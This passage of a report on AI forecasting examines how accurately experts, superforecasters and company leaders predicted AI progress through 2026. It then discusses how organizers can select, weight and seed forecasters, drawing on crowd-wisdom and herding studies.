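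In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about "time horizons". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures these by giving models software tasks and recording how long each takes a human expert. The 80% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts:

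| Group | 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The experts' two answers imply an oddly sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year means doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes another 1.2 doublings, and the experts' median put that in 2030, at least three years later. Together, the answers imply that the time horizon would grow at roughly its recent pace for eight months, then double only every two and a half years or more. The superforecasters' answers imply a much milder slowdown, to one doubling every 10 to 20 months after 2026. Medians of separate questions don't have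 to be consistent with each other, and some people may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but anyone relying on the 2030 figure would need to know those reasons.

This reversed the earlier pattern, in which experts tended to expect faster progress when the two groups disagreed. Among superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 rose 0.39 points on a ten-point scale of technological importance, compared with 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public.

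Superforecasters were also the most bullish group about AI's forecasting ability, as Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses. In results published in February 2026, their median date for AI to beat superforecasters on a standard test was 2028. By July, the test's organizers judged that several systems had probably drawn level, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. So superforecasters probably underestimated the pace of progress even on the one AI subject where they count as domain experts.

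LEAP's organizers misdescribed the question behind its most quoted result. They had written three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The first version of the report said that experts gave this scenario a 23% chance. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows that the organizers had actually asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality.

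Suppose one panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress and that everyone will recognize it if it comes. Another is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Both would answer 23%, so readers can't tell from the answers what either believes about AI. The institute has since corrected the description. In the eighth wave, it asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

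Forecasts from later waves will take much longer to check. In the tenth wave, held in June and July 2026, panellists forecast outcomes such as deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 under slow and rapid AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The institute does not appear to have published an overall accuracy score for LEAP's groups.

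### Todd's scoring, company leaders and AI researchers

The broadest comparison is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares 18 months of forecasts with events. Benjamin Todd is a member of the panel and a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

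He also scored himself. The table compares his LEAP forecasts with a typical one, where he gives it, and with events.

| Question | Todd | Others | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2026 | 32% | Mostly lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | Well below Todd on average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
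| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $225 billion (all leading AI companies) | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd counts three of his five formal forecasts as inside his stated ranges and the other two as much too slow. His scoring deserves some caution because he chose which forecasts to discuss, describes his own as rushed, and had argued in early 2025 that AI might advance very quickly, which gives him an interest in finding that cautious forecasters were wrong. The individual numbers are easy to check, though, and the biggest misses are clear. His ranking of the groups is less secure because it fits 2025 better than 2026, when the superforecasters moved ahead of the experts on time horizons.

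The leaders' record depends on how much credit a late prediction gets. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a small unsigned website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as missed. Three of the four came from company leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Elon Musk of xAI that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would be writing 90% of code. Anthropic has since reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Amodei's forecast was about code in general, so the filing doesn't show that it came true, but this is the kind of near miss that Todd's rule describes and that grading by a strict deadline leaves out. The website collects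 the "loudest" predictions, which are unlikely to be a fair sample.

People who write detailed scenarios of fast AI progress have a similar record. Lifland, whose MATH forecast had been far too low in 2022, later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and still found it too fast. They estimated that progress on the things they could measure had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and revised this to about 75% in July. Todd, who puts the figure at 70% to 90%, notes that revenue is an exception. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

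The worst misses were in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of these, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. In 2025, LEAP's median expert had given it a 60% chance by 2040. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted rapid progress in mathematics, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

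The researchers were filling in a survey, with no track records, discussion or reward for accuracy, so it would be unfair to treat their answer as a considered forecast. Earlier waves of the survey, including the one in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), show how unstable such answers are. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that the 2023 respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years sooner than respondents had said a year earlier, but expected the full automation of human labour only in 2116. Some of that 69-year gap is reasonable, because companies take time to adopt new technology, but wording alone can move even machine learning experts' answers by 10 to 15 years.

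### Why most forecasts were too slow

General forecasting skill does not seem to be enough for predicting AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well on other subjects seem to fail on it, for both human and AI forecasters. On ordinary questions, the best AI forecasters now roughly match professional humans. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that the professionals' lead in a contest was too small to be significant. Yet in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Alexander adds that some experts don't think there is an anomaly to explain.

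The usual explanation for superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress is that they rely too much on "no change". They built their reputations on questions where the status quo usually held, but assuming no change on a new AI benchmark is almost always wrong. This explanation fits the gap between superforecasters and experts in 2022, but it doesn't explain why the experts' forecasts were also too slow. The forecasters also expected some change. Hypermind's group expected the MATH score to almost double in a year, and the tournament's participants expected far more progress on climate technology than there was.

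Forecasters may have underestimated progress on MATH because they used the wrong base rate. A reader of Steinhardt's first post suggested looking at how quickly scores rose on earlier benchmarks after their release. On LAMBADA, scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same as the jump on MATH. Someone who had started from cases like that would still have been uncertain about MATH, but would have given a score of 50% much more than a tiny probability.

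Todd blames part of his own error on misreading growth on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling is an equal step. If a score rises from 5% to 10% in a year, someone who adds another five points each year will predict 15%, then 20%, while someone who continues the doubling will predict 20%, then 40%. Doubling can't continue to 100%, so the method fails near the top of a test, but most of the forecasts that missed were about tests where models still scored low. Todd's mistake fits LEAP's programming forecasts well. It doesn't explain MATH in 2022, because the score rose by nearly three doublings in a year, and a forecaster who had predicted one would still have been far too low.

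Progress also sped up after 2024. In early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster trend would last, and Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old one and the new one. That was a sensible hedge at the time, but the faster trend continued. By the end of 2025 he had stopped hedging this way, and he says his forecasts have been more accurate since. But the speed-up came too late to explain the errors forecasters made in 2021 and 2022.

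The remaining explanation is bad luck, which is a serious possibility because most of these questions depend on how fast large language models improve. If the models improved faster than anyone had good reason to expect, dozens of forecasts would be wrong for the same reason, and it would be a mistake to count them as separate errors.

Luck is a less convincing explanation when errors continue for several years. Forecasters can update each year on the latest results, so a calibrated group should overestimate progress about as often as it underestimates it. Since 2021, the misses on AI capabilities have mostly been underestimates. One exception is a survey for 2025 by the group AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses five benchmarks from the survey, and describes the median forecasts as "basically right" on two and too low by 20 points on only one.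 However, that survey asked about the coming year. Several of the worst errors came from questions about later dates, where people assumed, without saying why, that progress would slow down.

The best-supported explanation for the errors in 2025 and 2026 is therefore that forecasters gave too little weight to the current trend. Moving every AI forecast earlier would be an overcorrection, because *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, and most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment. It is better to check each capability forecast by working out the rate of progress it implies. If that rate is much slower than the recent one, the forecaster should be able to name what will cause the slowdown.

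## Choosing who may take part

Superforecasters and AI experts have each outperformed the other on AI questions at different times, so choosing one group over the other doesn't help much. An organizer also has to decide which individuals to admit. Organizers mostly use four kinds of gate, or limits on who may forecast.

- **Credentials**, such as a degree, a job or a list of publications, select for subject knowledge.
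- **A track record** selects for accuracy on whatever kinds of question are in the record, and for luck if the record is short.
- **A short test** of reasoning and probability selects for people who handle numbers well, whether or not they will put in the work.
- **An invitation** selects for people the organizer already knows or has heard about. It can bring in busy specialists who would never enter a public contest.

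Many projects combine several ways of choosing forecasters. The Good Judgment Project admitted only people with a bachelor's degree, then gave them about two hours of tests and an hour of training before they forecast anything. It had therefore already screened the "ordinary" forecasters in its results, and it selected again when it picked out the top 2% each season.

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) collects 89 correlations between forecasters' accuracy and things an organizer could measure. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The table gives the ranges across studies, with positive numbers meaning better accuracy.

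| What the organizer measures | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.30 to 0.75 |
| Earnings in a prediction market in another season | 0.18 to 0.25 |
| How often the person updates forecasts | 0.32 to 0.49 |
| Tests of reasoning and numeracy | 0.09 to 0.34 |
| Tests of political knowledge | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Level of education | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| Citations of the person's research | 0.00 to 0.15 |

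Past accuracy is the best guide to who will forecast well. How often people update their forecasts is also surprisingly useful, and an organizer can observe it within weeks. Credentials are among the worst guides, but most of the forecasts behind the table were about politics and economics, so it can't show how much a doctorate in machine learning helps with a technical AI question.

A track record takes much longer to build. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an article in the newsletter Telling the Future by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, puts the requirement at around 100 different questions, which took the project nine months. Researchers have therefore tried to replace the record with a test. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) used a method from educational testing that chooses tests to suit each person's level.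 The test scores were closely related to accuracy in a second, independent set of forecasts.

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a paper led by Mark Himmelstein of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a one-hour test that accounts for 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as well as superforecasters. The test includes some real forecasting questions, so full results take a month or more. In an earlier version, the reasoning tasks alone accounted for about 40% of the variation. Telling the Future notes that the test is better at spotting the weakest forecasters than the best ones. Only two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so admitting only the top quarter would have excluded a third of them.

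### How much a bigger crowd helps

A strict gate leaves fewer people, and a simple formula shows how much accuracy that costs. Take a forecaster's error to be the gap between their probability and the one that a person with all the available evidence would give. Let *s*² be the variance of one forecaster's errors, *r* the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, and *n* the number of forecasters. The variance of the sum of their errors is *ns*² for the individuals plus *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*² for the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance for their average:

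Error variance of the average = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

Adding people shrinks the second part toward zero but never reduces the first part, *s*²*r*, which is the error that forecasters share.

As an invented example, suppose an organizer can choose between 100 ordinary forecasters with *s*² = 0.09 and ten better ones with *s*² = 0.05, and that *r* is 0.5 in both groups.

| Number of forecasters | Ordinary | Better |
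|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.068 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| Unlimited | 0.045 | 0.025 |

The combined forecast of the ten better forecasters has an error variance of 0.0275, about 40% below the 0.0455 for the 100 ordinary ones. Two of the better forecasters would beat any number of ordinary ones.

The result depends heavily on *r*. If the ordinary forecasters came from many backgrounds and read different things, so that their errors had a correlation of only 0.2, 100 of them would have an error variance of 0.019 and beat the ten. The two groups tie when the ordinary crowd's correlation is about 0.3. Selection can also raise the correlation among the people admitted. If the ten all follow the same few researchers and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, they lose their advantage.

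The formula also assumes that a group's errors average out to zero. If everyone in a group forecasts 15 percentage points too low, the average squared error rises by 0.15² = 0.0225, however large the group is. The ten better forecasters would then have an error of 0.050, worse than the ordinary crowd's. This is a concern for AI questions because superforecasters' estimates in 2022 were too low.

### Small elite crowds against large ones

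Atanasov and colleagues made the most direct comparison of small elite crowds with larger ones. They used 136 questions on geopolitics, economics and public health from the last season of the Good Judgment Project. The elite crowds consisted of superforecasters, and the other crowds were more than three times as large. Some forecasters of each kind traded in a prediction market, and the rest worked in teams in a prediction poll. The table gives the average Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2.

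| System | Larger crowd | Elite crowd | Elite advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) | 20% |
| Team poll | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) | 23% |

Across the polls and markets combined, the researchers put the elite forecasters' advantage at 21%. The polls were 6% to 10% more accurate than the markets, a gap small enough to be chance. Who took part mattered more than how the researchers combined the forecasts. Even a plain average of the elite poll forecasts beat the most sophisticated combination of the larger crowd's forecasts.

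The elite crowds didn't need to be close to 100 people. The plain average of just two elite teams, with 24 to 28 members between them, scored 0.176, compared with 0.228 for the plain average of the whole larger crowd. But the elite forecasters were very active. On average, they answered more than 70% of the questions and made over five forecasts on each.

Besides selecting the elite forecasters, the project invited them to workshops and, in the polls, put them in teams with each other. Teamwork can't fully explain their better scores, because the elite traders worked alone and still had a 20% advantage. The advantage was also small compared with how much scores varied from question to question (about 0.15 standard deviations). It is therefore useful over a hundred questions but gives little assurance on any single one.

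Robin Hanson, an economist who invented the market design these crowds used, replied in *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He accepts that a manager who can watch a large group for years should pick out the best forecasters. In an earlier post, *Wanted*, he had reported that a few dozen of the thousands of participants in his own team's system supplied most of its value, and that they might not be the people one would choose from their CVs. Hanson's reply describes the study as covering 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, but those figures come from a separate comparison of two market designs in the same paper.

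Hanson wants to use prediction markets in law, policy and science, where people distrust one another's motives. He objects to limiting these markets to an elite because whoever certifies its members would come under pressure to favour some groups and exclude outsiders. He imagines a rule that only the top 2% of contestants may speculate on the stock market. The rule might well make share prices more accurate, but it would also give the certifying body great power. He recommends letting as many people as possible trade in public markets, but is more open to restrictions in private ones.

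The same distinction applies to AI safety. A company that uses forecasts to plan its own safety testing can reasonably pick a small group, which also limits how many people see confidential information. Atanasov and colleagues quote Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, as saying that Google's prediction markets had trouble with its most sensitive questions because anyone who looked at the prices became an insider. But if regulators or the public are to rely on a forecast of whether a company's model is dangerous, the company should not choose the forecasters.

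One of Hanson's readers made a more practical objection, that an organizer needs an open market to find the elite 2% in the first place. This is largely right. The Good Judgment Project found its elite by scoring thousands of people, and once entry is restricted, a newcomer who would have been among the best has no way to show it. Atanasov and colleagues themselves call finding elite forecasters with little or no record the main remaining challenge. An organizer can sometimes recruit elite forecasters whom someone else has already identified, but this works only if their skill carries over to the new questions.

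Two of the study's four authors, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, founded Good Judgment, which benefits from the finding. The project has published its data, so others can check the result. The case would still be weak if it rested on this group alone. Tetlock also co-wrote the adaptive testing paper, and Atanasov and Himmelstein have both worked with him.

### Other tests of select crowds

*The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, by Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, found the same effect in an online game in which people manage imaginary football teams. Each week a manager names one player as captain, and that player's points count double. The researchers ranked 61,635 managers by their results in earlier seasons, then found the captain that the top-ranked managers chose most often each week.

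Following the whole crowd's favourite earned about 280 points over the season, compared with 212 for copying a random manager. Every group of top-ranked managers, from one person to 10,000, earned more than 300. Very small groups gave erratic results, and adding managers beyond 10,000 steadily lowered the score. About 30 randomly chosen managers did as well as all 61,635, as the formula would suggest.

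Picking the single best person is much less reliable. The economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate member of a *Wall Street Journal* panel of about 50 in the second half of 2005. In the next six months, he ranked 34th on growth and 32nd on inflation. Mannes, Soll and Larrick, in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, tested what to do instead with about 28,000 forecasts of the American economy. The figures show how far each method's error fell below that of the average economist:

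- Follow whoever was most accurate last time: 15%
- Average everyone: 21%
- Average a small group of those who were most accurate last time: 26%

Three people were enough to beat the full average. But when the researchers repeated the exercise on laboratory estimates of things like distances and prices, and ranked people on only one previous answer, no small group did. Groups of seven beat the full average when people were ranked on a longer record.

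People choosing for themselves did worse than these rules. Mannes and colleagues asked 80 students to pick from 11 economists in each of 24 rounds, and showed them how accurate each economist had been. Only 16 students did better than they would have by averaging all 11 every time. When the students could choose any number of economists, they most often chose two, though six would have been the best fixed number. Choosing six would have cut the error only from 0.48 to 0.46.

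How the organizer ranks people matters too. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014), the authors proposed ranking each forecaster by how much they improve the crowd:

Contribution = average of (crowd's score with the forecaster − crowd's score without them)

One study tested weighting forecasters by how much each contributed to the crowd's accuracy, using 104 current events and 420 volunteers who had each forecast at least ten of them. Using only the 220 people with positive contributions, and giving more weight to the larger ones, closed 28% of the gap between the plain average and a perfect score. Weighting people by their own past scores was worse than the plain average. Almost everyone scores well on an easy question, so a high score is weak evidence of skill, whereas contribution rewards people for being right when the others are wrong. The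 method closed 39% of the gap on 90 new events, although it made the economic forecasts worse.

In forecasts of European inflation, the same method worked best with the top six contributors and was worse than averaging everyone when it used fewer than three. Six was the best number in hindsight, so it isn't a universal rule.

*A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods* (Olsson and Loveday, 2015) tested both approaches on surveys of professional economists in the United States and Europe. Choosing people by their entire history did no better than averaging everyone's forecasts, but choosing them by the last quarter or the last year cut the squared error by 16%. The best version of the contribution method cut it by 22%. A new method, which removed people one at a time and rechecked the group after each removal, cut it by 26%. Skill at forecasting an economy seems to go out of date, and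 skill at forecasting AI could well do so faster.

Data from Metaculus are much less favourable to small groups. A Metaculus employee analysed 1,033 yes-or-no questions that had each attracted at least 50 forecasters, comparing the full crowd with groups of the 5 to 30 people who had the best reputations when each question opened. These groups almost always did worse than the full crowd. The top five also did worse than the remaining forecasters, while groups of 20 or more reliably beat the remaining forecasters only on questions with fewer than 200 participants. Removing the people with the lowest reputations also made the crowd slightly worse.

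The most likely reason for the difference is effort. Metaculus scores a forecast over a question's whole life, and its top users may forecast once and never update. A large crowd always includes someone who has read the latest news. The Good Judgment Project's elite forecasters, by contrast, had agreed to keep working. Metaculus' reputation score may also be a poor measure of skill, because it partly reflects how much people take part. The employee also worked for a company whose main product is an open crowd, an interest disclosed in the analysis.

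In most of the Metaculus comparisons, the most accurate method used everyone's forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and extremized the result. An organizer with software that can do this has less need to exclude anyone. Metaculus also maintains a vetted group, its Pros, for work where sustained effort matters, such as comparing people with AI. It used them in a contest from January to April 2026, with 173 AI forecasting bots and 297 scored questions.

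### Open Philanthropy's AI questions

Only one comparison of an invited group with an open crowd is specifically about AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, paid for a public tournament on Metaculus with questions about benchmarks, computing power, publications and the economy. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the crowd's forecasts on the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023. Metaculus had run an earlier set of AI questions in late 2019 and early 2020 for an invited group of its top forecasters and AI safety experts.

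On questions whose answer was a number or a date, the invited group's average log score was 1.766 and the open tournament's was 0.701. These scores work differently from those on yes-or-no questions. Higher is better, and spreading probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. The open crowd therefore did a little better than an even spread, and the invited group did much better.

Selecting participants can't be credited with the whole difference, because the two groups answered different questions at different times. The invited group's average covers only 11 questions, so a few easy ones could have produced it. The average for all such questions on Metaculus was 2.17, higher than the invited group's, which shows how much scores depend on the questions. The invited group also combined two selection criteria, track record and credentials, so the comparison couldn't have shown which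 one helped even if the questions had been identical.

Prieto also found that forecasts were no more accurate on questions with more forecasters, over a range of about 25 to 100 people. The formula predicts this. With *r* at 0.5, going from 25 to 100 forecasters reduces the error variance by only 3%, too little to notice among 69 questions of very different difficulty. An organizer with 25 active people on an AI question should probably put further effort into finding better forecasters, or ones who think differently, rather than more similar ones.

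### How a gate fails

A gate based on too few past questions mostly admits people who were lucky. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 20 are skilled and answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, while the other 980 answer 60% correctly. Each gate below admits anyone who reaches its pass mark.

| Past questions | Pass mark | Skilled people admitted | Others admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 8 | 45 |
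| 30 | 24 | 12 | 17 |
| 100 | 75 | 18 | 1 |

In this invented example, more than four-fifths of the apparent elite after ten questions are ordinary forecasters who got lucky, while after 100 questions nearly all of the apparent elite are skilled. Real forecasters with top records also tend to move back toward the average. Among forecasters in the Good Judgment Project's polls who had not reached the elite, rankings in one season had a correlation of 0.38 with rankings in the next. If that held for everyone, a person two standard deviations above average, at about the 98th percentile, would on average be at about the 78th percentile a season later. In the project's markets, the correlation was 0.20.

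The table assumes independent questions, which AI questions often aren't. The crowd-size formula also applies to questions. If the luck in any two questions has a correlation of 0.1, 100 questions provide about as much information as nine independent ones. A selection test that scored people only on benchmark forecasts between 2021 and 2026 would have admitted those who expected fast progress, whether or not their reasons were good. They could all be wrong at once if progress slowed.

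Choosing forecasters by their long records can still select for the wrong skill. The Good Judgment Project identified superforecasters largely from their forecasts on geopolitics. Admitting only superforecasters to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament would have excluded the group that did better on AI.

Forecasting skill carries over only partly from one subject to another. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite Tetlock's finding that specialists' calibration inside their field correlated at 0.39 with their calibration outside it. Budescu and Chen found that people who improved the crowd's military forecasts tended to improve its political ones too. But among the European economists, only 27% improved the crowd's forecasts of both inflation and growth, while 41% improved only one. If expertise doesn't transfer reliably between two measures of the same economy, an organizer shouldn't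 assume that skill at forecasting elections will transfer to AI capabilities.

When questions resolve years from now, an organizer can also score people by how close they are to the crowd's average, without waiting for outcomes. This works fairly well in general. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that when researchers compared pairs of forecasters this way on 30 questions, the one closer to the average was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time. For AI questions, selecting forecasters this way would be dangerous because the average has usually been too slow, so the people who were right to disagree would be excluded.

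### Rules for setting a gate

1. Let anyone submit a forecast where you can, and apply the gate to which forecasts you count. You can change a weighting rule later, but you can't recover forecasts from people you turned away. Confidential questions are the main exception.
2. Make the gate only as strict as the record allows. With around 100 varied questions, selecting the top 2% to 5% is reasonable. With 30, use the record to remove the weakest people and keep the rest.
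3. Compare people on the same questions, and give credit for improving the crowd. Count recent questions more than old ones.
4. Take at least half of the questions in the record from AI, and mix benchmarks with company announcements, spending and regulation so that one trend can't decide the ranking.
5. Keep at least ten active people on every question and remove anyone who stops updating. Atanasov and colleagues suggest a minimum of five to ten per question, but those who join an AI forecast often know each other's views.
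6. Use credentials to decide whom to invite, and ignore eminence when deciding whose forecast counts for more.
7. Publish the rule before the forecasts come in, have someone with no stake in the answer apply it, and let new people try to qualify at least once a year.

A foundation with no existing pool of forecasters could invite 40 machine learning researchers and 40 people with good general forecasting records, and open registration to everyone else. It could give them all a one-hour test and drop the bottom quarter. Over the next three months it could ask 40 short AI questions, score everyone on them, and keep the better half of those who remained active. This would remove many of the worst forecasters, though it would not yet show who the best were.

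## Seeding a platform with forecasters, figures and money

Good rules on who may take part don't attract forecasters, and many technical AI questions get only a handful. Seeding means giving a new platform or question something to start from. An organizer can supply four things, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

| Seed | Evidence | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| A core of strong forecasters | Good evidence for elite groups working separately, only practice for adding them to an open crowd | They forecast once and don't return |
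| A first probability | Experiments on social influence, which mostly favour hiding it at first | People stay too close to it |
| Reference figures in the question text | Mostly practice | The figures go out of date |
| Money for trading | A randomized test of one market design, with play money | The subsidy is too small to interest experts |

### A core of strong forecasters

The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters beat crowds three times their size, but they worked in their own markets and teams. Adding a few of them to an open crowd may help much less. If ten strong forecasters say 40% and 90 other people say 10%, the median is 10%, the same as without the ten. The ten would set the median only while few others had forecast, or if the organizer gave their forecasts more weight.

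The core forecasters also have to keep their forecasts active. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of a question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. On a two-year question, that is 73 days. If an organizer paid strong forecasters for a single forecast at launch, those forecasts would be withdrawn in the third month.

When choosing Pro Forecasters, Metaculus asks for at least 75 resolved questions across several subjects and a year of experience. It also looks for clear written comments and a willingness to disagree politely. These are sensible criteria for choosing a core group of forecasters, because a good explanation helps other forecasters even when the forecast it accompanies doesn't change the median.

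### First probabilities, anchoring and herding

An organizer might want to post a first estimate so that newcomers have something to react to. This risks anchoring, in which forecasters tend to stay close to the first number they see. It also risks herding, in which they tend to move toward other people's answers, leaving the group with less independent information.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested herding on 144 students in Zurich. The students sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12 and estimated six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or neither.

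Seeing other people's answers greatly reduced the spread of estimates but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's combined estimate. The true answer also moved toward the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident. An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use explains how this can happen:

Squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − variance of their estimates

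Suppose three people predict a benchmark score that turns out to be 60. The table shows their forecasts before and after they see each other's.

| | Forecasts | Average | Squared error of the average | Average squared error of individuals | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30, 50, 70 | 50 | 100 | 367 | 267 |
| After | 45, 50, 55 | 50 | 100 | 117 | 17 |

The typical individual is now much more accurate, but the group's error is unchanged. The second set of forecasts also makes a score of 60 look very unlikely, although it was well within the range of the first set.

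The Swiss groups' errors did fall slightly, but partly by accident. The median first guess for murders was 170 and the true number was 198, but a few enormous guesses pushed the average up to 838. Students who saw an inflated average raised their low guesses toward the true number. On other questions, seeing the average could have increased their errors.

A wrong first signal can also last. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on a news site where readers rate each other's comments. Over five months they randomly changed the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. A false positive rating made later readers 32% more likely to rate the comment positively and raised its final rating by 25% on average, whereas readers corrected false negative ratings. Comment ratings, unlike forecasts, aren't scored against outcomes, so the effect on forecasters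 may well be weaker, but an organizer can't assume that a crowd will correct a bad starting number.

### When seeing other forecasts helps

Later experiments were more favourable to sharing. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, asked people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal, then let them see some other participants' answers and revise their own. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average improved. When everyone watched one central person, it improved only if that person pulled the group toward the truth. Government Executive's *Groups Are Often Smarter Without 'Opinion Leaders'* (2017) reports that control groups, whose members revised without seeing anyone else's answers, did not improve, so the gain came from seeing other people's answers rather than from having a second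 try.

The groups improved because the more accurate people changed their answers less. Suppose five people forecast a score that turns out to be 50. Their forecasts are 20, 20, 20, 45 and 45, which average 30.

- If everyone moves halfway to the average, the average stays at 30.
- If the two people at 45 don't move and the others go halfway, it rises to 33.
- If the three people at 20 don't move and the others go halfway, it falls to 27.

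Sharing numbers therefore helps when the people who know most are also the most stubborn. This pattern is plausible when people can judge fairly well how much they know, but some of the most confident people have been badly wrong about AI progress.

Open discussion is riskier because one talkative or senior person can dominate it. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) gives a simple way to estimate the risk. If one person, equally likely to be anyone in the group, pulls the group a short way toward their own view, the chance that the average improves is the share of people on the same side of the average as the truth. In the example, only the two people at 45 are on that side, so the chance is 40%. Exchanging only numbers had a much steadier effect because it limits how far one person can sway the rest.

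Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reached a compatible conclusion from four earlier experiments with 2,885 participants. Giving a few people more influence tended to help when some initial estimates were extremely high, because it reduced the weight of those outliers. It tended to hurt when the estimates were spread evenly around their average. The paper's model also predicts that it hurts when estimates are close together and too low.

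Forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too low, so the last case is a concern. An organizer can't check which case applies without knowing the answer, so exchanging numbers and written reasons is a safer default than a meeting. These experiments asked for numerical estimates, often of quantities that somebody already knew, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasting the probabilities of future events.

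### How long Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast

According to its general FAQ, Metaculus hides the Community Prediction on new questions "for a while" because the first few forecasts might otherwise bias the later ones. On many tournament questions, this "Hidden Period" is also meant to stop people copying the crowd.

Metaculus publishes no standard length for this period. An older version of the site hid the forecast until ten different people had answered. More recently, a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten complained of having to come back in three weeks, though that is one person's impression. The length seems to vary by question, so an organizer using the platform should ask for a specific length.

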